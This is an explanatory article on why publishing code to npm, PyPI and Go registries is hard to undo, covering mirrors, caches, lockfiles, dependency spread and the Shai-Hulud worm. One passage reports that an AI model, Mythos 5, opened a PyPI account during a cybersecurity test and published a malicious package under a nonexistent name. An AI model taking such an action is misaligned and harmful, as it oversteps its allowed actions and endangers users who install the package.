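# Irreversibility of Publishing Code to Package Registries

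## What happens when code is published to a package registry?

A package registry is a public service that stores packages of code and serves them to anyone who installs them. The best-known registries each serve one programming language: npm for JavaScript, PyPI (the Python Package Index) for Python, and RubyGems for Ruby. A package is a bundle of code with a name and descriptive data, and a release is one published, numbered version of it. *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages* (Sejfia and Schäfer, 2022) reports that the npm registry held over 1.7 million packages in September 2021 and received around 100,000 new public releases in a single week. The registry has since passed three million packages.

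### From the author's machine to the registry

Suppose a developer has a small JavaScript package, B, that formats dates. B is a folder on the developer's computer, with a file called package.json that lists its name, its version number and the other packages it needs. To publish B, the developer types `npm publish`.

The npm command-line program first packs the files into a compressed archive called a tarball. According to npm's documentation, the tarball includes everything in the folder by default, except files the author has excluded and a few kinds that the program always skips. A forgotten password file is therefore included unless an exclusion covers it. Running `npm pack --dry-run` lists the files that would be included without uploading anything.

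Next the program computes a hash of the tarball, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the tarball does, and sends both to the registry. The registry may require a one-time password from the developer's phone. It checks that the account may publish B and that nobody has used this version number of B before. Then it stores the tarball, adds the version to B's entry in its index and, unless the developer has chosen otherwise, moves a label called "latest" onto it. From then on anyone who types `npm install B` without a version number gets the new release.

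PyPI works in much the same way, except that the author builds the package first. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *The Packaging Flow*, a Python author usually makes two kinds of file from the source code: a source distribution, which the user's machine may still have to build, and one or more wheels, which only need unpacking. The author then uploads these with a tool such as twine. According to PyPI's *Upload API*, the first file uploaded for a new version creates the release, so the author does not open it in a separate step.

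### Who can publish

Registries mostly accept uploads without prior human review. Sejfia and Schäfer explain that anyone with an npm account can create a package, and its maintainers can upload new versions whenever they like. The registry hosts the tarball largely regardless of its contents. There are probably too many uploads for people to review them all. When Sejfia and Schäfer ran their detection software on 96,287 releases from one week, it found 95 previously unknown pieces of malware, or roughly one in a thousand. The true rate was probably higher, since their best classifier recognised only a little over 40% of the known malicious samples in a separate test.

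Since May 2026, GitHub has offered optional staged publishing on npm, the registry it owns. With staged publishing, a new release waits until one of the package's own maintainers approves it with a second authentication step. This confirms that the maintainers meant to publish but gives users little evidence about whether the code is safe.

Registries do check the credential used to publish. A build server cannot read a one-time password off a phone, so npm lets accounts create tokens that skip that step, and anyone who holds such a token can publish. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) sets out a plan to end direct publishing with these tokens around January 2027. PyPI also accepts tokens, but offers trusted publishing as an alternative. This gives a named build workflow a short-lived token for the upload, so nobody has to store a permanent one.

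An AI agent can hold a credential, just as a person can. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by running commands and using online services. After each command, the model receives the output and chooses the next command, often without anyone approving it.

Such an agent can get publishing rights when someone gives it a token, perhaps to release the software it has been working on. It can also find a token in a configuration file or among a build server's stored secrets, where credential-stealing malware looks too. Or it can register an account, as Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, did during a cybersecurity test that Anthropic reported in July 2026. The model came across setup instructions for a Python package that did not exist, opened a PyPI account and published a malicious package under the missing name, according to *What Anthropic's July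 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

How an agent got its publishing rights affects how many people its release can reach. A new account can claim only names that aren't taken, so its packages start with no users unless some instructions already refer to the name, as in the Mythos 5 case. An agent with a token for an established package can publish a release that reaches everyone who installs that package.

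### Which release an install command fetches

If one package needs another, the second is a dependency of the first. Software that installs a package, directly or through another package, is a dependent of it. In an example from npm's *package-locks*, A needs B and B needs C, which makes C a transitive dependency of A. Everyone who installs A also gets C, even though A's author never mentioned it. Much of the traffic on a registry comes from transitive dependencies. The package chalk, which only colours text in a terminal window, had almost 89 million downloads a week in 2021.

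A package usually specifies a range of versions for each dependency rather than one exact release, so users can get bug fixes without anyone editing a file. In the example, A accepts any B below 0.1.0, and B accepts any C below 0.1.0. Two shorthand forms are common. Under npm's conventions, `~1.0.4` accepts later bug fixes, such as 1.0.5, while `^1.0.4` also accepts new features, such as 1.1.0. Neither accepts 2.0.0, because a change in the first number means the release may break existing code.

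They depend on trusting the version numbers, though, and the author chooses those numbers. The web framework jasmin went from 0.0.2 to 0.0.3, which looks like a bug fix, but the new version contained code that sent passwords from web forms to an outsider's server.

Suppose now that A stands at 0.1.0 and that B and C each have a single release, 0.0.1. Everyone who installs A gets those. Then the developer of B publishes 0.0.2, and the developer of C, a different person, does the same. What a project receives when it next installs A depends on how it is set up:

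| Project | Release of B | Release of C |
|---|---|---|
| Has no lockfile | 0.0.2 | 0.0.2 |
| Has no lockfile, and uses a later A that accepts only B 0.0.1 | 0.0.1 | 0.0.2 |
| Has a lockfile from before the new releases | 0.0.1 | 0.0.1 |

A lockfile records the exact release, and usually the hash, of every package a project installs. npm writes one automatically, and later installations use it to rebuild the same dependency tree. In the middle row of the table, A's author has named one exact release of B, but installing A still installs a new release of C because B sets the version range for C.

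A's author also can't easily send a lockfile along with the package. According to npm's *package-lock.json*, npm has ignored lockfiles inside dependencies since version 12, so the author would have to pack copies of B and C into A's tarball instead. In general, a lockfile protects only the project that keeps it.

### Code that runs during installation

Many packages run code during installation, so the risk can begin before anyone runs the program itself. According to Sejfia and Schäfer, the npm client installs a package's dependencies, downloads its tarball, unpacks it and then runs any installation scripts the package specifies. These scripts can contain any shell commands, but most do ordinary setup work, such as fetching a file that was too large to include in the package.

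The package mogodb shows how an attacker can use an installation script. Its name is one letter short of mongodb, a very popular package, and two versions appeared on 1 August 2019. The script read the name of the user's computer and sent it to a server the attacker controlled. A user who mistyped mongodb when installing it therefore ran the attacker's code before writing any code that used the package.

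npm changed its default in July 2026. From version 12 of the client, a dependency's installation scripts do not run unless the project allows them, and GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) extends the block to packages that trigger a compiler without any explicit script. The project keeps its list of approved packages in package.json. This is a large change, but it is a change to the program on the user's machine and not to the registry, so people with older clients keep the old behaviour. It also leaves alone the code in the body of the package, which runs when the user's program calls it. Sejfia and Schäfer point out that a careful attacker may prefer to hide there anyway, since the client logs the commands in installation scripts to the screen.

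pip's *Secure installs* warns that using pip, Python's standard installer, by default "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". This happens because pip has to run code from a source distribution to build it. For packages of an older design, pip runs a file from the package just to learn its dependencies. Zahlman, in *Python packaging*, advises against using pip even to download an untrusted source distribution, because pip will try to build it. Wheels avoid this problem at installation, and a user can tell pip to accept only wheels. Otherwise, pip uses the source distribution whenever no wheel suits the user's machine.

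### Why a version number works only once

Once the developer publishes B 0.0.2, no one can publish different code under that name and version. On npm, this rule holds even after the author deletes the release, which npm says is for users' security and stability. If the contents could change, an author, or someone who stole the author's password, could replace code that other projects had already tested. A lockfile's hash would expose the change, but projects without a lockfile would install the new code.

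Until January 2015, PyPI let an author delete a file and upload another under the same name. Donald Stufft, who removed this option, told a Python mailing list that an author with a mistake in version 1.0 must now issue a new release. One developer objected that most of his repeat uploads only repaired a garbled description page. Stufft replied that authors could update the page without a new file, and Cordasco (2015), in *Closing the Delete File + Re-upload File Loophole*, suggested the suffix ".post", which Python reserves for such small corrections. The drawback for an honest author is therefore an untidy version number. Some other registries do allow overwriting, and npm lists this among the reasons two installations of the same project can differ.

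The rule also prevents authors from fixing a bad release in place. They can only publish a better one after it, and existing lockfiles still specify the bad release until their owners update them.

### What "taking it back" could mean

If B 0.0.2 turns out to contain something it should not, taking it back could mean removing the registry entry, removing every copy, or undoing what the code did. Whether it can be taken back depends on which of these is meant.

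Removing the registry entry is often possible. The registry's operators can remove a package they judge malicious. Authors can remove their own packages within limits, which on npm depend on the package's age, its downloads and whether other packages need it. The registry then stops serving B 0.0.2 to anyone, including projects that were using it without trouble. Their next installation may fail, so removing a release that wasn't dangerous can cause harm.

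Neither the author nor the registry can remove every copy of a release that strangers have already installed. Each installation left files on someone else's machine, and mirrors, which are copies of the registry that other people control, may also hold the tarball. The registry can count downloads, but it has no command to delete the files from those machines.

Deleting a package doesn't undo what its code has already done, and whether anyone can undo it depends on what the code did. npm's staff removed mogodb within minutes, but any computer names already sent to the attacker's server stayed there. In 2018 attackers used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish a version of eslint-scope, a popular JavaScript package, that uploaded its users' own credentials during installation. Stolen credentials can be revoked so that they stop working, and in June 2026 GitHub added a tool that lets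 its enterprise customers revoke all of a user's credentials at once. Leaked customer records can't be replaced the way a password can. The number of surviving copies is also a poor guide to the damage. A release with a harmless typo can stay on thousands of machines without leaving anything to repair, while a credential stealer that ran once on one build server can keep causing harm after every copy of it is gone.

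## Where do copies of a published package go?

Suppose the developer of B publishes 0.0.2, realises an hour later that the tarball contains a database password, and deletes the release from npm. By then copies may exist in any of the places below, none of which npm controls.

| Where the copy is | Who controls it | Does a deletion at the registry reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror of the registry | A university, a company or a private person | Only if the mirror's software acts on it |
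| Company caching proxy | The company | Depends on the settings |
| Content delivery network | The network's operator | Often not |
| Cache on a laptop or build server | The machine's owner | No |
| Container image | Whoever built or stores the image | No |
| Another project's code | That project's authors | No |
| Archive or malware collection | The collector | No, because the collector wants to keep it |

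### npm's change feed

npm, Inc., which ran the registry until GitHub bought the company in 2020, used to hear from such developers once or twice a week. Its standard answer is in npm's *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!*, a blog post from the 2010s that the company last edited in October 2020. The registry publishes a feed of changes that anyone can follow. npm put the number of mirrors fed this way at several thousand, and wrote that a new public package reached all of them within 2 to 3 seconds. If the author then unpublished it, npm deleted its own copy and sent a "delete" event to the mirrors, but it could not make any of them act on it. npm called a deletion after the first 24 hours "entirely a cosmetic change" and told authors to replace any password or key they had leaked.

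npm did not explain how it arrived at these figures, and later in the same post it mentions hundreds of computers, not thousands of mirrors. Following the feed doesn't have to mean storing tarballs, either. In 2017 npm was recommending it to developers who only wanted a list of package names. There were probably fewer complete copies than followers, though a single complete copy is enough to defeat a deletion.

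Mirrors used to be able to keep a connection to the feed open, and the registry sent each change as it happened. GitHub's *Changes and deprecation notice for npm replication APIs* (2025) set 29 May 2025 as the end date for the old endpoints. *package manager mirroring* (2026) describes the replacement as a list that mirrors have to request, in pages of at most 10,000 changes. How fast a release spreads therefore depends on how often each mirror requests the list. A mirror that does so every few seconds will be nearly as fast as before, while one that does so once a night may give the author most of a day before it copies a release. The figure of 2 to 3 seconds applies to the old feed, and neither npm nor GitHub appears to have published a new one.

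The new feed also leaves out each package's full metadata, so a mirror that reads that B has changed must go back to the registry for the details and the tarball. If the developer has unpublished 0.0.2 by then, the mirror finds nothing to fetch. Deleting a version quickly may therefore keep it off slow mirrors, although the developer can't tell which ones. Faults in the feed can also cause mirrors to keep deleted files. During the changeover thousands of packages were missing from the feed, and a mirror that never receives a delete event will keep the file even if the mirror's owner would have removed it.

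### Why files deleted from PyPI survive

Universities and cloud companies run mirrors of PyPI, often to give nearby users faster downloads. The usual program for this is bandersnatch. According to its documentation, it fetches each package's serial number from PyPI, which changes when the package does, then fetches the locations and hashes of the package's files and downloads whatever is new. The result is a folder of ordinary files that any web server can deliver to pip.

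An ordinary bandersnatch run adds files and leaves old ones in place by design. An April 2016 entry in the changelog in bandersnatch's *Mirroring tool that implements the client (mirror) side of PEP 381* describes as a bug that "a non-deleting mirror would delete packages" once they had disappeared from PyPI. An operator who wants to remove files has to run a separate command, either `delete`, which takes the names of particular packages, or `verify`, which checks the whole mirror against PyPI and can remove files that PyPI no longer lists. The current project page for bandersnatch labels both "dangerous", presumably because a mistake could wipe files that people need. Removal is also harder when PyPI deletes a whole package, because PyPI's public record of the package's files disappears too, and the mirror has to use its own records to work out what to remove.

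*Enhance bandersnatch mirror to optionally delete packages detected as no longer found*, a request on the project's issue tracker, describes a local mirror that copied a malicious package on 6 March. By the next day, PyPI had removed the package and bandersnatch had logged the removal. The files stayed on the mirror until 18 March, when the operator's staff found them while looking into a problem and deleted them by hand. The operator asked why bandersnatch could detect the removal but had no option to delete the files.

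Some mirrors delete files that have been removed from the original. Debian, Fedora and several other projects have long relied on rsync, a file-copying program that mirror operators run on a schedule to get an exact copy of the original. But such a mirror also copies the original's mistakes, such as the removal of a harmless release that somebody's software needs.

PyPI keeps most deleted files in its storage. In *An index for deleted PyPI packages / versions*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, a participant writing on PyPI's behalf explained that PyPI removes a distribution file from its underlying storage only when legally required, which is very rare. Deleting a release removes the listing that pip reads, but someone who has saved the file's full address may still be able to download it from PyPI's servers.

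### Caches, container images and copied code

Many companies put a caching proxy between their developers and the public registries. When the first developer requests B 0.0.2, the proxy fetches it from npm and stores it, and the next developer gets the stored copy. Common products include Sonatype Nexus, JFrog Artifactory and, for npm only, Verdaccio. velodex's *From bandersnatch*, a guide to moving to another Python package server, warns that in this mode nothing is present until someone requests it. A copy in a company's proxy is more worrying than a copy on a full mirror, because it means a person or program at that company requested the release.

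Whether a deletion reaches the company's copy depends on how the company has set up its software. According to *package manager mirroring*, Pulp, a program that can work as a cache or a full mirror, lets its users choose. Its "additive" setting keeps everything already stored and adds what is new, while "mirror_content_only" makes the local copy match the original at each synchronisation, so a deletion arrives only when the next one runs. Some organisations keep packages on networks with no internet connection. The velodex guide suggests filling the server on a connected network and then carrying its data directory across. Changes at the registry don't reach such a copy until somebody carries over an update.

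A content delivery network stores files on servers around the world so that web pages load faster. One of these, jsDelivr, serves files from npm packages directly to browsers. Once someone has requested a file, jsDelivr keeps it permanently, so that websites using it still work if the author deletes the original. If the file contains a password, the author has to ask jsDelivr as well as npm to remove it.

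npm and pip both cache downloaded files in a folder on the user's machine, and build services often keep that folder between runs to save time. A project whose lockfile names B 0.0.2 may keep installing it from such a cache after the registry has stopped serving it. This keeps builds running, but it can also keep a malicious release in use.

A container image bundles a program with everything it needs, including installed packages, so that it starts the same way on any machine. If a developer built an image of a program that uses B while B 0.0.2 was current, the image contains B's files. Image registries also copy images to one another. Harbor, a widely used registry, can send copies to Docker Hub or the large cloud companies' registries on a schedule or whenever someone uploads an image. It identifies content by its hash and copies an image's signatures along with it, so a signed image that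 contains a bad release still passes its signature check wherever it is copied. To get rid of B 0.0.2, each owner has to build a new image without it and replace the old one everywhere it runs. npm can't warn these owners directly because it has no record of which images contain B.

Developers also copy code directly. Some paste a dependency's source into their own repository, and A's author could pack B into A's tarball, as the previous section described. Website developers routinely use tools that merge dozens of packages into one large script. The merged script may not contain the name B or the version number 0.0.2, so an owner who is warned about the bad release may search for it by name and find nothing. Deleting the release from the registry does not remove any of these copies.

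### Copies that people keep on purpose

The forum thread about deleted PyPI releases began with an announcement from a backer of StableBuild, a company that takes daily snapshots of PyPI. The backer complained that Google had several times deleted releases of jaxlib, a numerical library, and that a project naming one of those releases could suddenly fail to build. StableBuild therefore set up a public archive of everything deleted from PyPI since September 2023, with download links that need no registration. The archive was still growing in 2026, and a page on StableBuild's *python-package-sync-tool* offers the files of a release that disappeared from PyPI around 17 April of that year.

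One participant warned that the archive probably held a lot of malware that PyPI's administrators had removed, and StableBuild responded by adding warnings to packages that appear on a public list of known malicious packages. Another asked about a case in which an author notices within five minutes that a release contains legally protected secrets, but an efficient mirror has already made them permanently public. That participant wanted a direct, private way to request removal and eventually found a support address deep in StableBuild's terms of service.

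The author's legal position may also be weak. Under the PyPI terms quoted in the thread, someone who uploads openly licensed code confirms that PyPI and "any mirroring facility, public or private" may redistribute it. The terms don't define a mirroring facility, and the participants could not settle whether an archive of withdrawn files is one.

Security companies also keep copies of malicious packages. *OSS Malicious Package Analysis in the Wild* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that these companies regularly scan new packages on the registries and publish the names and versions of the malicious ones. They usually keep the packages themselves private because they regard them as valuable assets. Some collections are public, including one of 1,397 packages from the monitoring company Datadog. Deleting these copies would do some harm, because people who build malware detectors need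 samples to test them on. A sample in a research collection is also unlikely to infect anyone by accident.

### How much removed malware stays available

In *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023), Guo, Xu and colleagues checked 14 PyPI mirrors in mainland China, Hong Kong, the United States, South Korea and Indonesia for 2,035 malicious packages that PyPI had removed. Tsinghua University's mirror still held 1,661 of them, or 82%, and Tencent's held 67%. The Korean company Kakao's mirror held 11%, and Alibaba's held five packages. Given these differences, how many removed packages a mirror keeps seems to depend a lot on how its operator runs it.

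The high percentages are probably overestimates for malicious packages in general, because the researchers used four of these mirrors, including Tsinghua's and Tencent's, to obtain packages that PyPI had already removed. A package that had disappeared from every mirror was much less likely to be in the sample.

Guo and colleagues divided the life of a malicious package into an incubated period, from its release to its discovery, and a residual period, from its discovery to its last recorded download. The study's best-known number, 72.34%, is the share of packages whose residual period was longer. This was true of 622 of the 861 packages with download records, which is 72.24%, so the printed figure seems to contain a small error. The number is easily misread as the share of malicious packages that stayed on mirrors, and *PackageIntel* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites it in roughly that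 way, although two of the lead researchers worked on both papers.

The comparison is weak evidence of how long packages stayed available. A package discovered after one day and last downloaded two days later counts towards the 72%, and a single late download by a security scanner can lengthen the residual period. The residual period also starts at discovery, so it includes any time the package spent on PyPI before its takedown. The download records cover PyPI's own file servers, which keep deleted files, so a late download may not have involved a mirror.

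Zhou and colleagues searched mirrors to get malicious packages for their own research. They compiled a list of 23,730 such packages from datasets, company reports, blogs and social media, and looked for the missing ones on 23 mirrors (12 of PyPI, six of RubyGems and five of npm). They obtained 9,141 packages, but about 6,500 of these came from four ready-made datasets, not from mirrors. The rest of the list came from sources that gave mostly names and version numbers. According to the paper's breakdown, they obtained about 2,500 of the roughly 13,000 packages in that part, or 19%. This is probably a better guide than the Tsinghua figure to how often an outsider can recover a removed package from a public mirror, though it mixes several registries and the search covered only some of the existing mirrors.

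*PackageIntel* used a language model to collect reports of malicious packages from 21 sources, then checked whether popular PyPI mirrors still offered them. By 1 May 2024 it had found 781 on Tsinghua's mirror, 168 on Tencent's, 53 on one run by the website Douban, nine at Beijing Foreign Studies University and one at Alibaba. A later version, *IntelliRadar*, raised the total to 1,981 packages that mirror operators had confirmed. The latest scan listed on IntelliRadar's *rq5 availability* page dates from 5 January 2025. According to the same page, Douban's mirror redirects to Tencent's and the Beijing university's to Tsinghua's, so some of the counts may overlap.

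Tsinghua's mirror team replied that most of the listed packages no longer existed on PyPI, but that the synchronisation mechanism had prevented their deletion, and that it was clearing them in bulk with other tools. Tencent cleaned up its mirror and asked the researchers for a list it could use to do this automatically. Neither operator was trying to keep malware. According to *PackageIntel*, mirrors receive no formal notice when PyPI removes a malicious package, and a shared, machine-readable list of removals would probably fix much of this.

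*Beyond Takedown* (Bae and Yagemann, 2026) found an even larger gap in the package system for the Go programming language, where Google holds the main copy. Go developers put code in a public repository, usually on GitHub, instead of uploading packages, and Google's proxy stores a copy of a version when someone requests it. Bae and Yagemann traced a campaign in which attackers republished legitimate Go packages under new owner names with a hidden downloader inside. They scanned a year of entries in Go's public index, 12.3 million in total, and found 2,289 malicious versions.

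The researchers then checked which of these versions remained available after their repositories disappeared. In June 2025, 74 of the repositories were already gone from GitHub, and in July Google's proxy still served all 74 matching versions. In a larger comparison, 1,577 of 1,586 (99.4%) were available. This is weaker evidence than the 74 cases because the researchers downloaded the files in July and checked GitHub in August, so some of the repositories may still have been online at the time of the download.

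After Bae and Yagemann reported their findings, Google's Go team dealt with 1,377 versions on the proxy. A central copy that keeps nearly everything by default can therefore still be fairly easy to clean, because one report reaches the people who control it. The developer of B, by contrast, would have to find and persuade the owner of each npm mirror.

### Whether a surviving copy does harm

Anyone can download a malicious package from a mirror that has it, but that doesn't mean anyone has installed it. pip downloads from PyPI unless the user or the user's employer has configured it to use another source. Many malicious packages also rely on a misspelt name, so a new victim would have to make the same typing mistake while using a mirror that had kept the file. Bae and Yagemann state that they measured availability and that the number of victims remains unknown.

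Download counts don't show how many times a malicious package infected someone, because researchers and security scanners download these packages too. In the records that Guo, Xu and colleagues examined, pip accounted for 81% of the downloads, mirroring programs for 5%, and `requests`, a Python library for fetching files from scripts, for nearly 14%. Most of the downloads by mirroring programs and `requests` were probably machines collecting copies. The pip downloads are harder to interpret because both developers and scanners can use pip. The package colorwed was downloaded 1,605 times after its discovery, and nobody knows how many of those downloads were infections. *PackageIntel* estimates that identifying a package prevents more than 100 downloads on average, but this figure doesn't separate infections from other downloads either.

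The harm can also depend on computers that the attacker controls. Guo, Xu and colleagues found that the malicious part of a PyPI package was usually short and left anything complex to a second program that the package downloads when it runs. A surviving copy of such a package does little once the attacker's server is offline, but while the server is running, the attacker can change what the copy downloads. The malicious Go packages all fetched their programs from 20 web domains, and the Windows programs available there changed on a 31-day cycle. Shutting down those domains might have protected more people than removing every copy of the packages.

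The password in B 0.0.2 is different because it can cause harm without anyone running the code. Even one stranger who opens the tarball can use it, and the developer will probably never find out who has looked. Replacing the password makes the old one useless in every copy, including those nobody knows about, so npm's advice to replace it immediately holds even if the deletion went through within seconds.

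## How does a release reach the software that depends on it?

Most of the copies described so far sit in storage until someone requests them. A release has more effect once other people's software installs and runs it, which often happens without anyone choosing that release.

### How a version range lets a release in

Suppose a company's website uses package A, which accepts any version of B below 0.1.0. The company keeps no lockfile, and its build server installs every package from scratch whenever someone changes the site. At 10:05, B's developer publishes 0.0.2. At 10:20, an employee corrects a spelling mistake on the home page, and the build server runs `npm install`, which picks the newest version of B that A accepts. The site now runs B 0.0.2. Nobody at the company decided to change B, and perhaps nobody there knows that the site uses it. A's author did nothing that day either, and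 may have set the accepted range years ago. The same would happen with ten packages between the site and B, as long as the package that depends directly on B accepts the new version.

Java packages, by contrast, commonly name one exact version of each dependency, and the installer uses that version unless another one appears earlier in the dependency graph (Google, 2021). A new release therefore usually doesn't reach dependent software until a maintainer edits the version number, which delays malicious releases and fixes alike. Writing after the discovery of a serious flaw in a Java library, Google noted that npm's open ranges can deliver a fix with the next build, but that "pulling in new fixes can also pull in new problems".

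### What a lockfile delays and what it keeps

If the company has a lockfile from the day before, the 10:20 build installs B 0.0.1, and so does every later build until someone updates the lockfile. An employee might do that by running `npm update` or accepting a change proposed by Dependabot, a GitHub tool that looks for newer versions of a project's dependencies. If B 0.0.2 appears and disappears between two updates, the site never installs it.

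How strictly an installer follows the lockfile depends on the program and the command. Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) compared seven installers in *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* and found that `npm install` follows the lockfile unless it conflicts with package.json, in which case npm silently chooses versions that fit package.json. `npm ci` stops with an error if the two conflict, so it is safer for a build server. Pipenv, a Python installer, looks for new versions by default even when a lockfile exists, and then rewrites the file.

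Gamage and colleagues also checked 4,859 popular open-source projects on GitHub and found that 81.4% had a lockfile in their repository by March 2025. Nearly all the Go projects and about 89% of the JavaScript projects had one, compared with only three of the 323 projects that used Gradle, a Java build tool. The sample left out projects with fewer than ten contributors or no recent activity, so the share among all projects is probably lower.

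The lockfile can also preserve a bad release. If the company updates its lockfile at 11:00, while npm still offers B 0.0.2, its builds keep requesting 0.0.2 even after B's developer publishes a repaired 0.0.3. The hash check passes every time because it only confirms that the downloaded file matches the hash in the lockfile.

If npm removes the release, a build without a cached copy fails, which at least alerts the company. If B 0.0.2 has a security flaw but no malicious code, npm will normally leave it available, and the builds will keep succeeding with the flaw included. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a choice between giving every user the same code and keeping dependencies up to date.

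### How many packages depend on one another

Zimmermann and colleagues measured how far a release could spread on npm. They mapped the dependencies among 676,539 packages, using npm's records up to April 2018. The average package had 2.8 direct dependencies, but these had dependencies of their own, so installing it meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Express, a popular JavaScript web framework, brought in 47 other packages, while the core of Spring, a comparable Java framework, brought in ten.

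The five most influential npm packages each had between 134,774 and 166,086 dependents, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the registry. Influence was even more concentrated among maintainers. There were 391 maintainers whose packages could each affect more than 10,000 others, and 20 maintainers together could reach more than half of npm.

In the same study, the average package reached about 230 others. By the study's definitions, this number should equal the average number of packages trusted, because both count the same pairs of packages. The two figures differ, so they probably come from different counts. The graph also links package names and ignores version ranges, so it gives an upper limit on how many packages could receive a particular release. A package that nobody installs counts as much as one with millions of users.

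A newer study, *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026), took about 1.08 million npm packages from a September 2023 list and worked out the full set of dependency versions an installer would choose for each package's current version. Of these packages, 61.3% had at least one dependency, and 21.6% had a known vulnerability somewhere among their dependencies. Half of the cases came from 23 vulnerabilities. Projects with old lockfiles may well be worse off, because these figures are for current versions.

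A flaw in Log4j, a logging library for Java programs, prompted Google's post. It let an attacker run code on other people's servers. Google's corrected count, on 19 December 2021, was over 17,000 affected packages on Maven Central, the main Java registry, or about 4% of the total. This counted only packages affected through log4j-core. Google's first count, on 16 December, a week after the flaw became public, was 35,863 packages, or over 8%. People still quote that number, but it is too high because it included packages that used only log4j-api, a part of the library that turned out not to have the flaw.

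Google's figures for depth come from the earlier, larger count. Only about 7,000 of the packages named Log4j as a direct dependency. In more than 80% of the packages, Log4j was more than one level down; most had it five levels down, and some had it nine. Because Java packages usually name exact versions, a fix at the bottom of such a chain may require a new release at each level above it. In less than a week, maintainers had fixed about 13% of the affected packages, which Google considered fast. For earlier critical flaws in Java packages, 48% of the affected packages were ever fixed.

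### How slowly fixes arrive

*A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traced 832 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in Java packages to the projects that used those packages. The median vulnerability affected nine projects, and the most widespread affected 4,386. Nine vulnerabilities, about 1%, accounted for 38.6% of all cases in which a project depended on a vulnerable package. Most bad releases may therefore reach few projects, with rare exceptions that reach thousands.

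The researchers could determine when the project adopted the fix in 1,677 cases. The median delay after the fixed release was 110.6 days for projects with no sign of Dependabot, and 10.4 days for projects that had set up Dependabot to propose every new version. Dependabot may not have caused the whole difference, since owners who install it may also be more attentive. The 1,677 cases are only 3.8% of the total, and they include only projects that eventually adopted the fix, so the typical delay across all affected projects is probably longer.

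Most of the fixes seem to have arrived by accident. Hasan and colleagues read 171 of the proposed changes and issues linked to these updates, and only 7% mentioned the vulnerability. The rest were routine updates that happened to include the fix. A project that updates everything quickly therefore gets both fixes and malicious releases early.

### A worked example

A simple formula shows how the number of projects reached depends on the exposure window, the time between a bad release's publication and its removal:

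expected dependents reached = D × f × (1 − e^(−rT))

Here D is the number of dependents, f is the share whose settings accept a new release, r is the number of times each of them rebuilds per day, and T is the exposure window in days. If a project rebuilds at random moments, the chance that it doesn't rebuild during the window is e^(−rT), so the part in brackets is the chance that it rebuilds at least once.

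Suppose a package has 1,000 dependents, of which 60% accept new releases and rebuild once a day on average. A bad release that lasts one hour reaches about 25 of them, one that lasts three hours reaches about 70, and one that lasts 72 hours reaches about 570. The number rises almost in proportion to time at first and then levels off towards 600. Shortening the release's lifetime from three hours to one therefore spares about 46 projects, almost as many as the 51 or so spared by shortening it from 72 hours to 48, which removes twelve times as many hours.

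The rate r matters as much as the window. Projects with lockfiles take in a new release when they update, not when they rebuild, and the delays that Hasan and colleagues measured roughly indicate how often they update. If those delays follow the same curve, a median of m days means r is 0.693/m. The table holds D and f fixed and varies r.

| Exposure window | One rebuild a day | Median delay of 10.4 days | Median delay of 110.6 days |
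|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 25 | 2 | Fewer than 1 |
| 3 hours | 70 | 5 | Fewer than 1 |
| 72 hours | 570 | 109 | 11 |

These numbers are only illustrative. The value of f is a guess, and if only 10% of dependents accepted new releases, the three results in the first column would fall to about 4, 12 and 95. Real builds are also more frequent during working hours, so a release on a Monday morning will probably reach more projects in its first hour than one on a Saturday night.

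The formula also gives every project the same rebuild rate. Suppose that a tenth of the 600 projects rebuild ten times a day and the others never do. The average is still one rebuild a day, and a one-hour window still reaches about 20 projects, but a 72-hour window reaches only 60. The results are therefore much less reliable for long windows than for short ones.

T can be wrong in either direction. Cached copies can lengthen it, and a cooldown setting, which makes the installer ignore very new releases, can exclude a project from the count. A project that a release reaches isn't necessarily harmed. A "dependent" may be anything from an abandoned experiment to a program on thousands of computers.

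### Spread through stolen credentials

The formula assumes that D stays fixed while the release is available. That assumption failed in September 2025, when a worm (a program that copies itself from one victim to the next) called Shai-Hulud spread on npm.

CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes malware that spread through npm packages. When a developer installed an infected package, the malware searched their computer for credentials and sent them to the attacker. It also used the credentials to log in to npm as that developer, add its code to their other packages and publish new versions.

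Those other packages need not be connected to the first one. Suppose the developer of C installs an infected colour-conversion package for a private project. C doesn't use that package, so a search of C's dependencies wouldn't find it. But if the worm finds the developer's npm credentials, it can publish an infected release of C. The version ranges in the earlier example then carry that release through B and A to the company's website. For this kind of attack, the measurements of how many packages each maintainer can reach are probably a better guide than the links between packages.

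Counts of infected packages in the first wave differ widely. Krebs on Security (2025), a news site, reported at least 187 on 16 September. A week later, CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) reported over 180 and traced the start of the attack to the package @ctrl/tinycolor. CISA reported over 500 the same day, but it may have counted releases instead of packages, since one package can have several infected releases. CISA told organisations to search their lockfiles and company caches for infected versions and to replace all developer credentials immediately.

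A second wave began on 24 November 2025. According to the timeline in the blog post *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2025), the first infected packages appeared at 03:16 GMT and included 36 from the open-source project AsyncAPI. The worm reached packages from the software company PostHog within about 55 minutes, and packages from Postman, another software company, roughly an hour after that. In Postman's own account, *Root Cause Analysis*, Chehab wrote that the worm had hijacked 17 of the company's packages and that infected versions were available for about six hours. In the worked example, a release available for six hours reaches about 130 of the 1,000 dependents, not counting any further packages the worm infects through them.

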